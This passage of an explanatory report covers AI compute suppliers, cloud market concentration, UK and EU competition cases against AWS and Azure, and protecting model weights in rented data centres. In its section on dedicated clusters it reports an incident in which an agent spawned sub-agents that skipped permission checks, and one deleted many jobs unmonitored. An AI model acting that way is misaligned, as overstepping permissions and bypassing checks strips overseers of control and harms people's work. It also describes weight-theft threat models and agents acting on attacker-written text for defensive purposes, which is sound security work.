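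Smaller suppliers risk being unable to build the capacity they have sold. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimates that an AI lab's commitment to Nscale, a British company, is worth 3,133 times Nscale's annual revenue. A lab that relies on such a supplier may get the capacity late or not at all.

Share price falls in October suggest that investors link the suppliers to the labs. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the $70 billion figure circulating among investors. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 per cent that day, Oracle's 6 per cent and Nvidia's 3 per cent. Investors had reached the higher figure by adjusting OpenAI's revenue upwards to compare it with that of Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners as its own, while OpenAI does not. OpenAI's business had not shrunk. Cape Fear Advisors found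 no mention of OpenAI in the suppliers' regulatory filings for that day or the next, and cautions that the record shows only a sequence of events. Still, the news about OpenAI probably contributed to the falls.

A bigger fall came on 5 November, when the Nasdaq lost 5.5 per cent. Reuters attributed it to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending, and to fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The election fears make the fall weaker evidence about the labs' ability to pay. Two weeks later, Anthropic raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so investors were evidently still willing to fund at least one of the two labs. The autumn's events showed that bad news about one lab can raise doubts about several suppliers at once, but not what would happen if a lab stopped paying.

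### How concentrated is the market?

Synergy Research Group gave AWS 29 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Competition authorities often condense such figures into the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The three largest cloud companies alone contribute

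29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410.

This is a lower bound, because every other firm would add to it. If none of the others had more than 5 per cent, they could add at most 184, for a total just under 1,600. The 2023 American merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so the cloud market as a whole would be somewhat below that threshold. A shift of two percentage points from one of the three to another would change the lower bound by less than 100.

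A global index does not show regional differences. In Europe, the American hyperscalers have about 70 per cent of the cloud market and European companies have 15 per cent, according to figures cited in *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026).

The index is also a poor guide to concentration in AI computing, which is only part of what cloud companies sell. In AIStockWire's ledger of signed AI contracts, Oracle and Microsoft each have about 19 per cent and Amazon has 16 per cent, which gives a lower bound of about 980 for the index. On this measure, the supply of AI computing is no more concentrated than the cloud in general and may be less so. Buyers are more concentrated than suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic have 47 and 43 per cent of the contracts, which gives an index of about 4,000. However, the ledger covers only signed contracts and leaves out the machines that Google and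 Meta build for themselves.

Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic, a major customer of both, but the index treats them as independent rivals. The company that signs a contract to supply computing also does not always run the machines. Brackett notes that in 2025 Google agreed to supply OpenAI with computing that would come from CoreWeave. In such an arrangement, Google gets the customer, CoreWeave provides the hardware, and both depend on OpenAI's business.

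### The case that AI entrenches the hyperscalers

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained equity or a share of revenue, and certain rights to be consulted or to limit what the labs did. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to switch clouds, deprive other developers of chips and skilled engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

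Anthropic confirms the concern about information in its prospectus, where it warns investors that its cloud partners gain "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate" and may put their own need for chips ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, said in November 2026 that the stakes created the deep conflicts regulators had worried about.

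Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, but their shares carry no votes. A founders' company holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The hyperscalers' influence comes largely from what they sell and whom they sell it to. Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. As a buyer, OpenAI has depended even more on one company. Microsoft received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, according to accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Custom chips also make it harder to leave a provider, because a lab that has tuned its software for Amazon's Trainium must rework it to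 run well on other chips.

Scarcity also pushes labs towards long contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its multi-year agreements. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this was one of the two main reasons the company gave for its operating loss of $567 million. A lab could keep its options open by renting month to month, but it would pay much more, and few suppliers can offer large amounts of capacity for a decade.

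### The case that AI opens the market

Both labs now buy from many more companies than they once did. Amazon and Microsoft together account for only 53 per cent of OpenAI's signed contracts, and Oracle for 41 per cent. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers make up 31 per cent of its total. Oracle and SpaceX became major suppliers of AI computing by signing one or two very large customers, without first winning over the banks, retailers and ministries that make up the ordinary cloud market.

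Anthropic has also made itself easier to supply by building software that divides its work among chips from different makers and across several clouds. This lowers its costs and lets it make suppliers compete for its business. The company says the software took years of significant investment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so most cloud customers could not expect to copy it.

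*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) argues that such developments make the market more open than its concentration suggests, citing heavy investment, frequent innovation and small firms' ability to raise money. As developers do more fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) and inference, smaller clouds may also be able to serve them, because this work does not need the giant sites that large training runs do. The paper concludes that the hyperscalers' influence on AI has so far been positive on balance, because their money and computing power made it easier for new developers to start. Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported the project, but the authors say none of them is responsible for its content.

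Even so, Meyers and Bourreau found that the hyperscalers were winning a higher share of AI developers' business than of cloud business in general. That may no longer be true of the largest contracts. The contracts with Amazon and Microsoft, together with the minimum commitment to Google's cloud, make up about 43 per cent of the value on AIStockWire's ledger, compared with the three companies' 62 per cent share of the wider market. This comparison somewhat overstates the newcomers' share, because it counts SpaceX's cancellable contract at its maximum value and leaves out any further TPU business that Google may win.

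Labs could further reduce their dependence on cloud companies by having their own data centres. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, other companies find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing from them. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, and Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its investment. The programme would remove the cloud company's software and margin, but not necessarily its technology, since Google designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom.

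AI seems to have brought in new suppliers, but mostly ones that were already very large or had a very large backer. This has given the labs bargaining power. A hospital or a small software firm has gained much less, because it buys too little to draw a new supplier into the market and has to compete with the labs for the same scarce chips.

### Neoclouds in Europe

European governments hope local neoclouds will offer an alternative to the hyperscalers. Saari and Wu studied 19 European providers of AI computing for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and found four strategies. Some combine smaller suppliers to gain scale, while others specialise in regulated customers such as hospitals and armed forces. A third group adds services to raw computing, and a fourth runs marketplaces for spare capacity.

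AI chips lose their value within two to six years, compared with five to ten for ordinary cloud hardware, so every provider must keep them busy almost all the time to recover the cost. Most European neoclouds borrow the money and pledge the chips as collateral, whereas hyperscalers have largely paid for theirs out of profits. If demand drops or Nvidia releases a better chip, the collateral loses value but the neocloud still owes the same amount.

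Hospitals and defence ministries probably do not buy enough computing to keep neoclouds' servers fully used. Many of the largest neoclouds therefore rent capacity to the hyperscalers, which use it for overflow. These neoclouds depend on excess demand from the companies they were supposed to compete with. CoreWeave grew in much the same way, with Microsoft as its main customer, though it had access to the much larger American market.

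Nvidia also both helps and threatens these companies. It invests in them and supplies their chips, but it runs a competing marketplace and controls much of the software that developers use. Customers have reasons to stay with the hyperscalers, including free credits and staff who already know the systems. AI developers value the hyperscalers' sales channels, as Anthropic's revenue shows.

Saari and Wu criticise European policy for concentrating on training. They call this "handover blindness", because a company may train its model on a public supercomputer such as LUMI and then run it for customers on an American cloud. Their argument rests partly on the expectation that training will matter less as models stop improving. Developments in 2026 give this little support, since models improved rapidly and Anthropic still put most of its compute into research and development. The handover is still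 a problem, because a model generates revenue and processes users' data where it runs.

One recommendation is that Europe pool public and private demand on a shared platform, so that local providers have enough customers to use their capacity. Oracle and SpaceX each grew by serving one huge customer, and under this plan many smaller customers acting together would take that role. This would be slower and harder to organise, and a government might have to accept older chips or higher prices for some years.

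Greater competition among suppliers may do little for sovereignty. Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Cerebras and Lambda are all American, like the hyperscalers whose business they are taking. Of the companies named in the two labs' supply contracts, only Nscale has its headquarters outside the United States. A lab that moves its work from Azure to Oracle gets a better price or an earlier delivery date, but its computing stays under the US government's authority.

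## The British and European competition cases against Amazon and Microsoft

British and EU regulators have each investigated how easily ordinary cloud customers, such as banks, shops, hospitals and ministries, can leave AWS or Microsoft Azure, and both concluded that leaving is hard. Britain has so far relied mostly on voluntary changes by the two companies, while the European Commission brought both clouds under binding rules on 8 December 2026.

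### What the British investigation found

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, began its cloud investigation in October 2023 and reached its decision on 31 July 2025. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) divides the cloud into two markets, both covering the UK and the European Economic Area. Infrastructure as a service is raw computing, such as processors, storage and networking. Platform as a service is ready-made tools for building and running applications. Many smaller firms sell platform tools, but they depend on other companies' infrastructure, so the CMA did not think they put much competitive pressure on the infrastructure providers.

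Microsoft and AWS each had 30 to 40 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market in 2024, and Google had 5 to 10 per cent. For years the two leaders had earned returns well above their cost of capital, which strong competition would normally erode. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year.

A low switching rate could mean that customers are happy, and many praised the providers' quality and innovation, so the case for lock-in rests on the obstacles to switching that the CMA found. One is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its data centres. It most affects small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Another is that each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a customer that leaves must rebuild part of its software and retrain its staff.

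Microsoft's software licences are a separate problem. Many companies need Windows Server or the database program SQL Server, which they can run on Azure or on a rival cloud. For some of these products, Microsoft charged AWS and Google a higher wholesale price than some of its Azure customers paid at retail. A rival will struggle to win a customer if it has to pay Microsoft more for the software than the customer would pay on Azure.

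The CMA cleared some other practices. It found that rivals could profitably compete against discounts for committed spending. It also saw no present harm in cloud credits, the free computing that providers give to attract customers, but warned that this could change if the credits grew. It calculated that prices 5 per cent above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year, though this was a hypothetical figure, not an estimate of actual overcharging.

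The CMA thought AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much. Microsoft, AWS and Google were far stronger in AI than other clouds, but AI chips had few customers, mostly model developers. These chips are not a substitute for the ordinary servers that other customers rent. Access to AI models brought in a small part of the three companies' revenue and seldom determined which cloud a customer chose. The CMA expected AI to matter more over time.

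### Voluntary changes in Britain

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status". A 2024 British law lets the CMA give a powerful technology firm this status and then write binding rules for that firm alone. The group called this the only effective remedy that could deal with all the problems it had found.

In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps on egress fees and interoperability, the ability of different companies' systems to work together. Microsoft and AWS agreed to waive egress fees for British customers who move even a single service to another cloud, and to give them at least 180 days to finish, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Customers who use several clouds at once would pay no more than the cost of moving data between them.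 The firms also promised direct links between their data centres and with Google's, and a process for competitors to request interoperability.

The board argued that this would bring benefits sooner, and it kept the option of formal action. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Civo, a small British cloud company, doubted that anyone could enforce voluntary promises. But the firms agreed to write the fee changes into customers' contracts, which gives customers something to enforce. The promises on interoperability are looser, and in some, a company commits only to keep improving a product.

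Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing, so the CMA opened a strategic market status investigation into its business software in May. On 16 October the CMA proposed designating Microsoft, and it must decide by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). Adshead (2026) reported in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* that 25 organisations had supported designation earlier in the investigation. One of them, the Open Cloud Coalition, put the annual cost to the public sector at £60 million. The coalition's members include Google, which would gain from cheaper licences.

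The board also reviewed the voluntary changes in October and concluded that AWS and Microsoft could do more. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that on 19 November the agency asked developers how they use Kubernetes, an open-source program for running software across many machines, and identity management, which controls who may do what in a cloud account. Both topics largely concern engineering work, which lower fees do not reduce.

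### From preliminary view to designation in the EU

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets special duties for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. A company normally qualifies by meeting size thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users of its service in the EU. Cloud companies had avoided designation because they sell mostly to other companies, which makes their end users hard to count (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The Commission can also designate a smaller or harder-to-measure service after an investigation, and on 18 November 2025 it opened separate investigations into AWS and Azure.

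On 25 June 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers, which had no immediate effect on customers. Neither company met the numerical thresholds, and both could still contest the findings (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

The European Commission made its final decisions on 8 December. According to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, Amazon and Microsoft are the EU's largest cloud providers and have led the market for nearly two decades, and their services have proprietary features that make it difficult for businesses to leave. The companies have six months to comply, until June 2027, after which a breach could cost either one up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

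Amazon plans to appeal and argues that the decision could raise costs and deter investment, according to GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026). Microsoft considers the European market highly competitive. It also objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud (Faisal, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, 2026). This objection has some merit because Google is a strong competitor in AI, but by the CMA's figures Google's share of cloud infrastructure is at most a third of Amazon's or Microsoft's. Both companies also rejected the CMA's findings in 2025.

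The designation's likely effect is less certain. Kirkwood identifies two duties that clearly fit the cloud. One bars a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between the software services they reach through its platform, and the other requires continuous, real-time data portability. The act's drafters wrote few of its other duties with the cloud in mind. A third Commission investigation, also open since November 2025, is still examining whether the existing duties are adequate.

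The two regulators also disagree about AI. In June the Commission said that AWS's and Azure's AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and that the two providers appeared to keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems. Eleven months earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited role in customers' choices in an overlapping market. Demand for AI grew enormously in between, so both may have been right at the time. But the Commission gave no figures in its announcement, and in its December summary it made the milder claim that investments in AI reinforce a dependence that already existed. The lock-in clearly predates generative AI, and the evidence that AI has made it worse so far consists mostly of the Commission's own statements.

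### What would get cheaper for an AI customer

Lower egress fees are the easiest remedy to measure. From 12 January 2027 the EU's Data Act, a separate law that covers far more providers than the two gatekeepers, prohibits charges for switching clouds, including charges for transferring the data. At 5 cents a gigabyte, for example, an AI developer would have paid $50,000 to move a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data. A developer renting 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each spends more than that in two hours.

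The main costs of moving a training cluster are larger than the egress fee. The developer must find another supplier with thousands of connected chips available, and keep paying the old one if its contract sets a minimum. The Data Act's ban does not cover early termination terms, as GeekRadar notes, so it would not release Anthropic from its minimum commitment to Amazon. The developer may also have to rework its software for different chips. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for a week during the move would cost about $5 million at the same price, a hundred times the egress fee.

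A fine-tuned model is easier to move if the customer has the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Transferring it out at 5 cents a gigabyte would cost $100, so the fee was never much of an obstacle. A company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model can load it onto another provider's chips and test its speed and accuracy there.

If the company has instead fine-tuned a closed model through a service such as Bedrock, it normally can't take the weights with it. If another cloud offers the same model, the company can export its own examples and repeat the fine-tuning there. Otherwise it must start from a different model and check everything again. The Data Act is unlikely to help much, because its definition of exportable data excludes the trade secrets of providers and third parties, and a closed model's weights are a highly valuable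 trade secret. A rule that forced developers to hand over the weights would remove this form of lock-in, but it would also give a copy to every customer who asked.

Interoperability could help most with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. For example, an insurer might have an agent on Azure that reads incoming claims, looks up policies and drafts replies. Besides the model, the agent needs permission to open the right files, a trigger that starts it when a claim arrives, and a record of what it did. GeekRadar illustrates the difficulty of moving such a service with a simpler case, a shop that copies all its product photographs to a new cloud and finds that new uploads no longer produce thumbnails, because the trigger and the permissions were not moved.

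AWS and Microsoft have begun to support two open standards for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models a common way to connect to tools and data, and A2A lets agents from different makers work together. The insurer would have less to rewrite when switching clouds if both support the same standards. The Digital Markets Act's rule on switching software could also help it replace Microsoft's agent software with a competitor's while staying on Azure. In either case, the insurer would still have to set up permissions again, test how the agent handles unusual claims and satisfy its own auditors. This takes more work for an agent than for a thumbnail program, because an agent with a wrong permission can do more damage.

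AI may reduce some of this work. The CMA expects coding agents to lower the engineering effort of switching "at least to a degree", and AWS now has a tool that helps AI coding assistants draft permission policies. AI is well suited to rewriting software for a different system because the new version can be tested against the old one. But agents may help customers move onto a cloud more than they help them leave it. Microsoft designed its migration agent to bring customers from their own machines onto Azure. The CMA anticipates that such agents will also help customers move between clouds, but a provider has little reason to make its own agent good at moving customers to a competitor.

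Licensing rules would matter to the insurer if its policy records sit in a SQL Server database, but not to a lab training a model, which has little need for Windows or SQL Server. The CMA could, for example, require Microsoft to charge rival clouds no more than it charges its own cloud's customers, or to let customers use licences they have already bought on AWS or Google. The insurer could then choose a cloud for its AI without paying extra for its database. Even after designation, the CMA would have to write and consult on a specific rule before imposing either requirement.

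### Separating clouds from AI models

A more drastic remedy would bar cloud companies from owning AI developers or competing with them. Neither the CMA nor the Commission has proposed this. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman from Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, argues for it. The paper draws on the American tradition of regulating railways, telephone networks and utilities, which has at times barred network owners from entering their customers' lines of business and required them to serve everyone on equal terms. It also suggests a public cloud as an alternative to the private ones.

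Unlike cheaper switching, separation would address the conflicts of interest between labs and the cloud companies that supply, part-own and compete with them. A rule of equal treatment would be a milder response, but it is harder to apply when chips are scarce, because equal prices do not determine who gets them first.

Separation would deprive AI developers of the hyperscalers' money. Meyers and Bourreau, who wrote their study for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, are more cautious about intervention because the hyperscalers have helped new AI developers. That help matters most to a young company that needs a very large cluster before it has any revenue, and much less to Anthropic now that it can raise money on the stock market. A rule could therefore restrict stakes in large, established labs while allowing investment in new ones, though the cloud companies would then have less to gain from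 backing a newcomer that succeeds.

### More connections and fewer common failures

Customers who can use several clouds are less exposed when one fails. Microsoft's worldwide outage of 12–14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing, according to Kirkwood. The CMA lists resilience as one benefit of cheaper transfers and better connections between clouds. A customer gets this benefit only if it keeps a working copy of the service elsewhere and practises switching to it, which costs money every month.

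Using a second cloud as a backup is much more practical for AI inference than for training. A company that uses Claude through two clouds can send its requests to the second when the first fails, as long as the second has spare capacity. A lab would have to keep a second cluster idle, or interrupt other work on it, to protect training in the same way. Few labs would do this during a chip shortage, even if the two clouds were well connected.

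Each connection also needs securing. AWS, for example, now lets customers use their AWS identities with outside services. This saves them from managing a second set of passwords, but an intruder who takes over one account may then reach systems at another company. Agents increase the risk because they have their own permissions and act on outside text, which an attacker may have written.

None of this makes lock-in a good security policy. An open standard that many experts examine may be safer than dozens of connections that customers build themselves, and the CMA's package includes AWS work on security across clouds. But a regulator that orders a company to open an interface should also specify who checks the software that connects to it and who can cut off a connection during an attack. Otherwise, a provider could cite security whenever it wanted to refuse a competitor, and the regulator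 would have trouble telling a real objection from an excuse.

### Competition among American companies

The companies best placed to gain from these cases are also American, so many customers who switch would stay under American jurisdiction. Google and AWS would benefit most directly from a rule on Microsoft's licences, and Google can compete for customers who leave Amazon and Microsoft without being subject to the new gatekeeper duties.

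The Commission nevertheless presents its case partly as a matter of sovereignty. In the June announcement, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that open and competitive cloud markets "secure Europe's tech sovereignty". The decision may help somewhat. European providers also benefit if customers can leave Amazon and Microsoft more easily, and a ministry that can move its systems in weeks has less to fear from a cut-off than one that needs years. The decision may also cause political trouble. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers* (2026) said the June step risked angering Washington.

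The CMA said that it was not its job to decide policy on technological sovereignty or to sponsor domestic suppliers, because these involve tradeoffs that are for the government to make. Some members of Parliament want the government to use its purchasing to support alternative providers. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* reported complaints from smaller cloud companies that public contracts favour the largest firms.

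Opening those contracts to more bidders would serve both competition and sovereignty, while reserving them for domestic firms would create a tradeoff between the two. By the CMA's figures, Microsoft, AWS and Google together supply between 65 and 90 per cent of cloud infrastructure in Britain and the EEA, so a buyer that excluded them would lose access to most of the market's current capacity and many of its specialised services. Local providers might grow to fill the gap if the contracts were large and long enough. A hospital that wants ordinary storage might not have to wait long, but a buyer that needs thousands of the latest AI chips would have few domestic bidders to choose from.

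## Protecting model weights on rented hardware

An AI lab that serves its model from a rented data centre has to put a copy of the weights there. If it adds suppliers to get better prices or spare capacity, more companies could make a mistake that lets someone steal the weights.

A developer cannot recall model weights once they are stolen. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with selected researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating on the internet. A thief also avoids the cost of training the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) noted that GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Anyone with a stolen copy can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

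Weights are still easier to guard than many other AI secrets, because they are a very large set of files that few people need to read directly. Training know-how is harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation.

### Who could copy the weights

A stolen password or key is often enough to let outside attackers in. Brackett cites a 2023 report by the security firm Orca, which found that attackers began using AWS keys exposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, within two minutes.

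The attackers then have to get the weights out. A two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic therefore restricts how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which gives it more time to notice a theft. Some experts interviewed by RAND thought such limits were very useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and severely hamper legitimate work.

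Another customer of the same cloud may be running programs on the same machine, with only software separating the two customers' programs. An attacker who uses this route doesn't have to break into the data centre, because anyone can open an account.

The provider's staff maintain the machines and the software that separates customers, and some have physical access to the hardware. A well-designed cloud prevents staff from reading customers' data in normal operation, but it is harder to protect a machine from a skilled person who has it on a workbench.

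A government could order the cloud provider to hand over a copy of the weights, recruit one of the provider's employees or seize the data center. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret, but warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. In a national cloud, the host government is best placed to use that power.

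Cloud customers faced all four threats before AI, but a frontier model is an unusually valuable target. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report by the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes off other ways of copying a model's abilities. The company also expects its exposure to grow as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security, which gives some support to Brackett's forecast about the rush for chips.

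### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. It defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
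|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logs and ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All copies kept on a limited number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
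| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

The number of copies matters from SL2 upwards, because a thief can take a less secure copy however well a lab protects its main systems. Developers sometimes still keep weights on their own research machines and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

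The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels. They disagreed about the highest level, where some believed that SL3 measures would stop everyone and others believed that no system could seriously hinder the best attackers. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft describing what SL5 might involve. They work for a non-profit task force that wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

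The draft would confine the weights to "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connections. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The design covers training and the lab's internal use of its models. Serving the public is a separate problem because a public service has to accept outside requests. RAND thought that doing so at SL5 would need new kinds of hardware.

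### Where the labs say they stand

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a security standard it calls ASL-3. Its earlier standard, ASL-2, covered opportunistic attempts to steal weights, and ASL-3 was meant to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing. Anthropic narrowed that promise the same month by revising a footnote, according to its policy changelog (Anthropic, 2026). The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and any insider working for a state.

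Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 puts sophisticated insiders out of scope for ASL-3, defining them as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 is therefore weaker in at least one respect than RAND's similarly named SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. The report also puts states with new attack methods out of scope.

In the August report, Anthropic kept both exclusions and said that no frontier developer could yet withstand such states. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to set targets, which do not show what level the company has reached. Its February 2025 framework recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.

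Anthropic has since begun testing stricter isolation. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype and run work in it to measure how much productivity fell, but it had not built matching physical security. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it plans to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matters more as it leases buildings itself and takes over work that a cloud company used to do.

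### Are a cloud company's employees insiders?

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders led to a public argument about its cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage, but its weights were in many ordinary data centres belonging to these three companies, which also compete with it in AI. He wrote that a team from one of them could, with an executive's approval, get nearly unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights.

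Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Another employee thought the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people at a cloud company with authorised access to the weights. He did not include people who could only reach the machines, and he thought Anthropic was well protected against them. He admitted he did not know why the policy defined the term by access to "systems that process model weights", which could cover far more people.

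A third commenter defended cloud providers by pointing to AWS's Nitro system. Amazon designed it so that no employee can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking such protections. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic described the measures data centres would need to resist physical attacks. Most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

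Habryka guessed that there was about a 6 per cent chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. That seems high, since the executives would risk prison and their company would risk losing the trust of all its cloud customers. His argument that a lab's weights are no safer than the provider's data centres is stronger. Outsiders also have to take a lot on trust in this dispute. Anthropic does not discuss the arrangements with its partners in public, and according to ai.rud.is it withheld caveats on six of the ten security controls listed in its August report.

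### When the separation between customers fails

The database flaws that Wiz found in 2022 could have given an attacker access to other customers' data on Azure. Wiz reported its findings to Azure and Google Cloud, and both fixed the flaws.

Wiz later found similar weaknesses in services built for AI. In 2024 it showed that a customer of Hugging Face or Replicate, two companies that run models for others, could upload a malicious model and use it to reach other customers' private models. AI services are particularly exposed because some common model file formats can contain code as well as weights.

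In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a serious flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use Nvidia's chips. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, and the flaw could let a program escape its container and take over the whole machine, including other customers' data and models. Wiz estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. It had found a comparable flaw in the toolkit a year earlier, and Nvidia fixed both. Wiz advised providers never to rely on containers alone to separate customers, and to add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

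Researchers found these flaws before anyone was known to have used them to steal a frontier model. The 2025 flaw supports Brackett's point about container escapes because providers in many countries use the same Nvidia software.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but did not reach the weights. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

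### Dedicated clusters and shared services

The lab is the only customer on a dedicated training cluster, so it does not share hardware with potentially hostile customers. It also knows which programs should be running, and it needs the cluster in only one or a few places. But researchers constantly run new code there, and the cluster may contain the newest model months before its release.

AI agents make this harder to supervise. In one incident in Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and Anthropic learned of them only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.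 The company has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, and it plans to use AI to search records of its internal work for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

An inference service runs more predictable software, so a lab can restrict it more tightly. But it has to accept requests from outside users at all hours, often at many sites and in several companies' clouds. A cloud provider can reserve machines for one model, which removes most of the danger from other tenants but not the danger from the provider's own staff and management software.

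### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights even from the company that runs the machine. The design varies between chips, but a lab sending its weights to a rented server would typically follow these steps.

1. **Measured start-up.** As the server starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The processor combines each new fingerprint with the previous result, so that R(new) = H(R(old), H(software)), where H is the hash function and R is the stored record. Software that starts later can add to the record but cannot erase what is already there.
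2. **Signed evidence.** The lab sends the server a random number. The processor signs that number, together with its record, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old answer from a time when the machine was clean.
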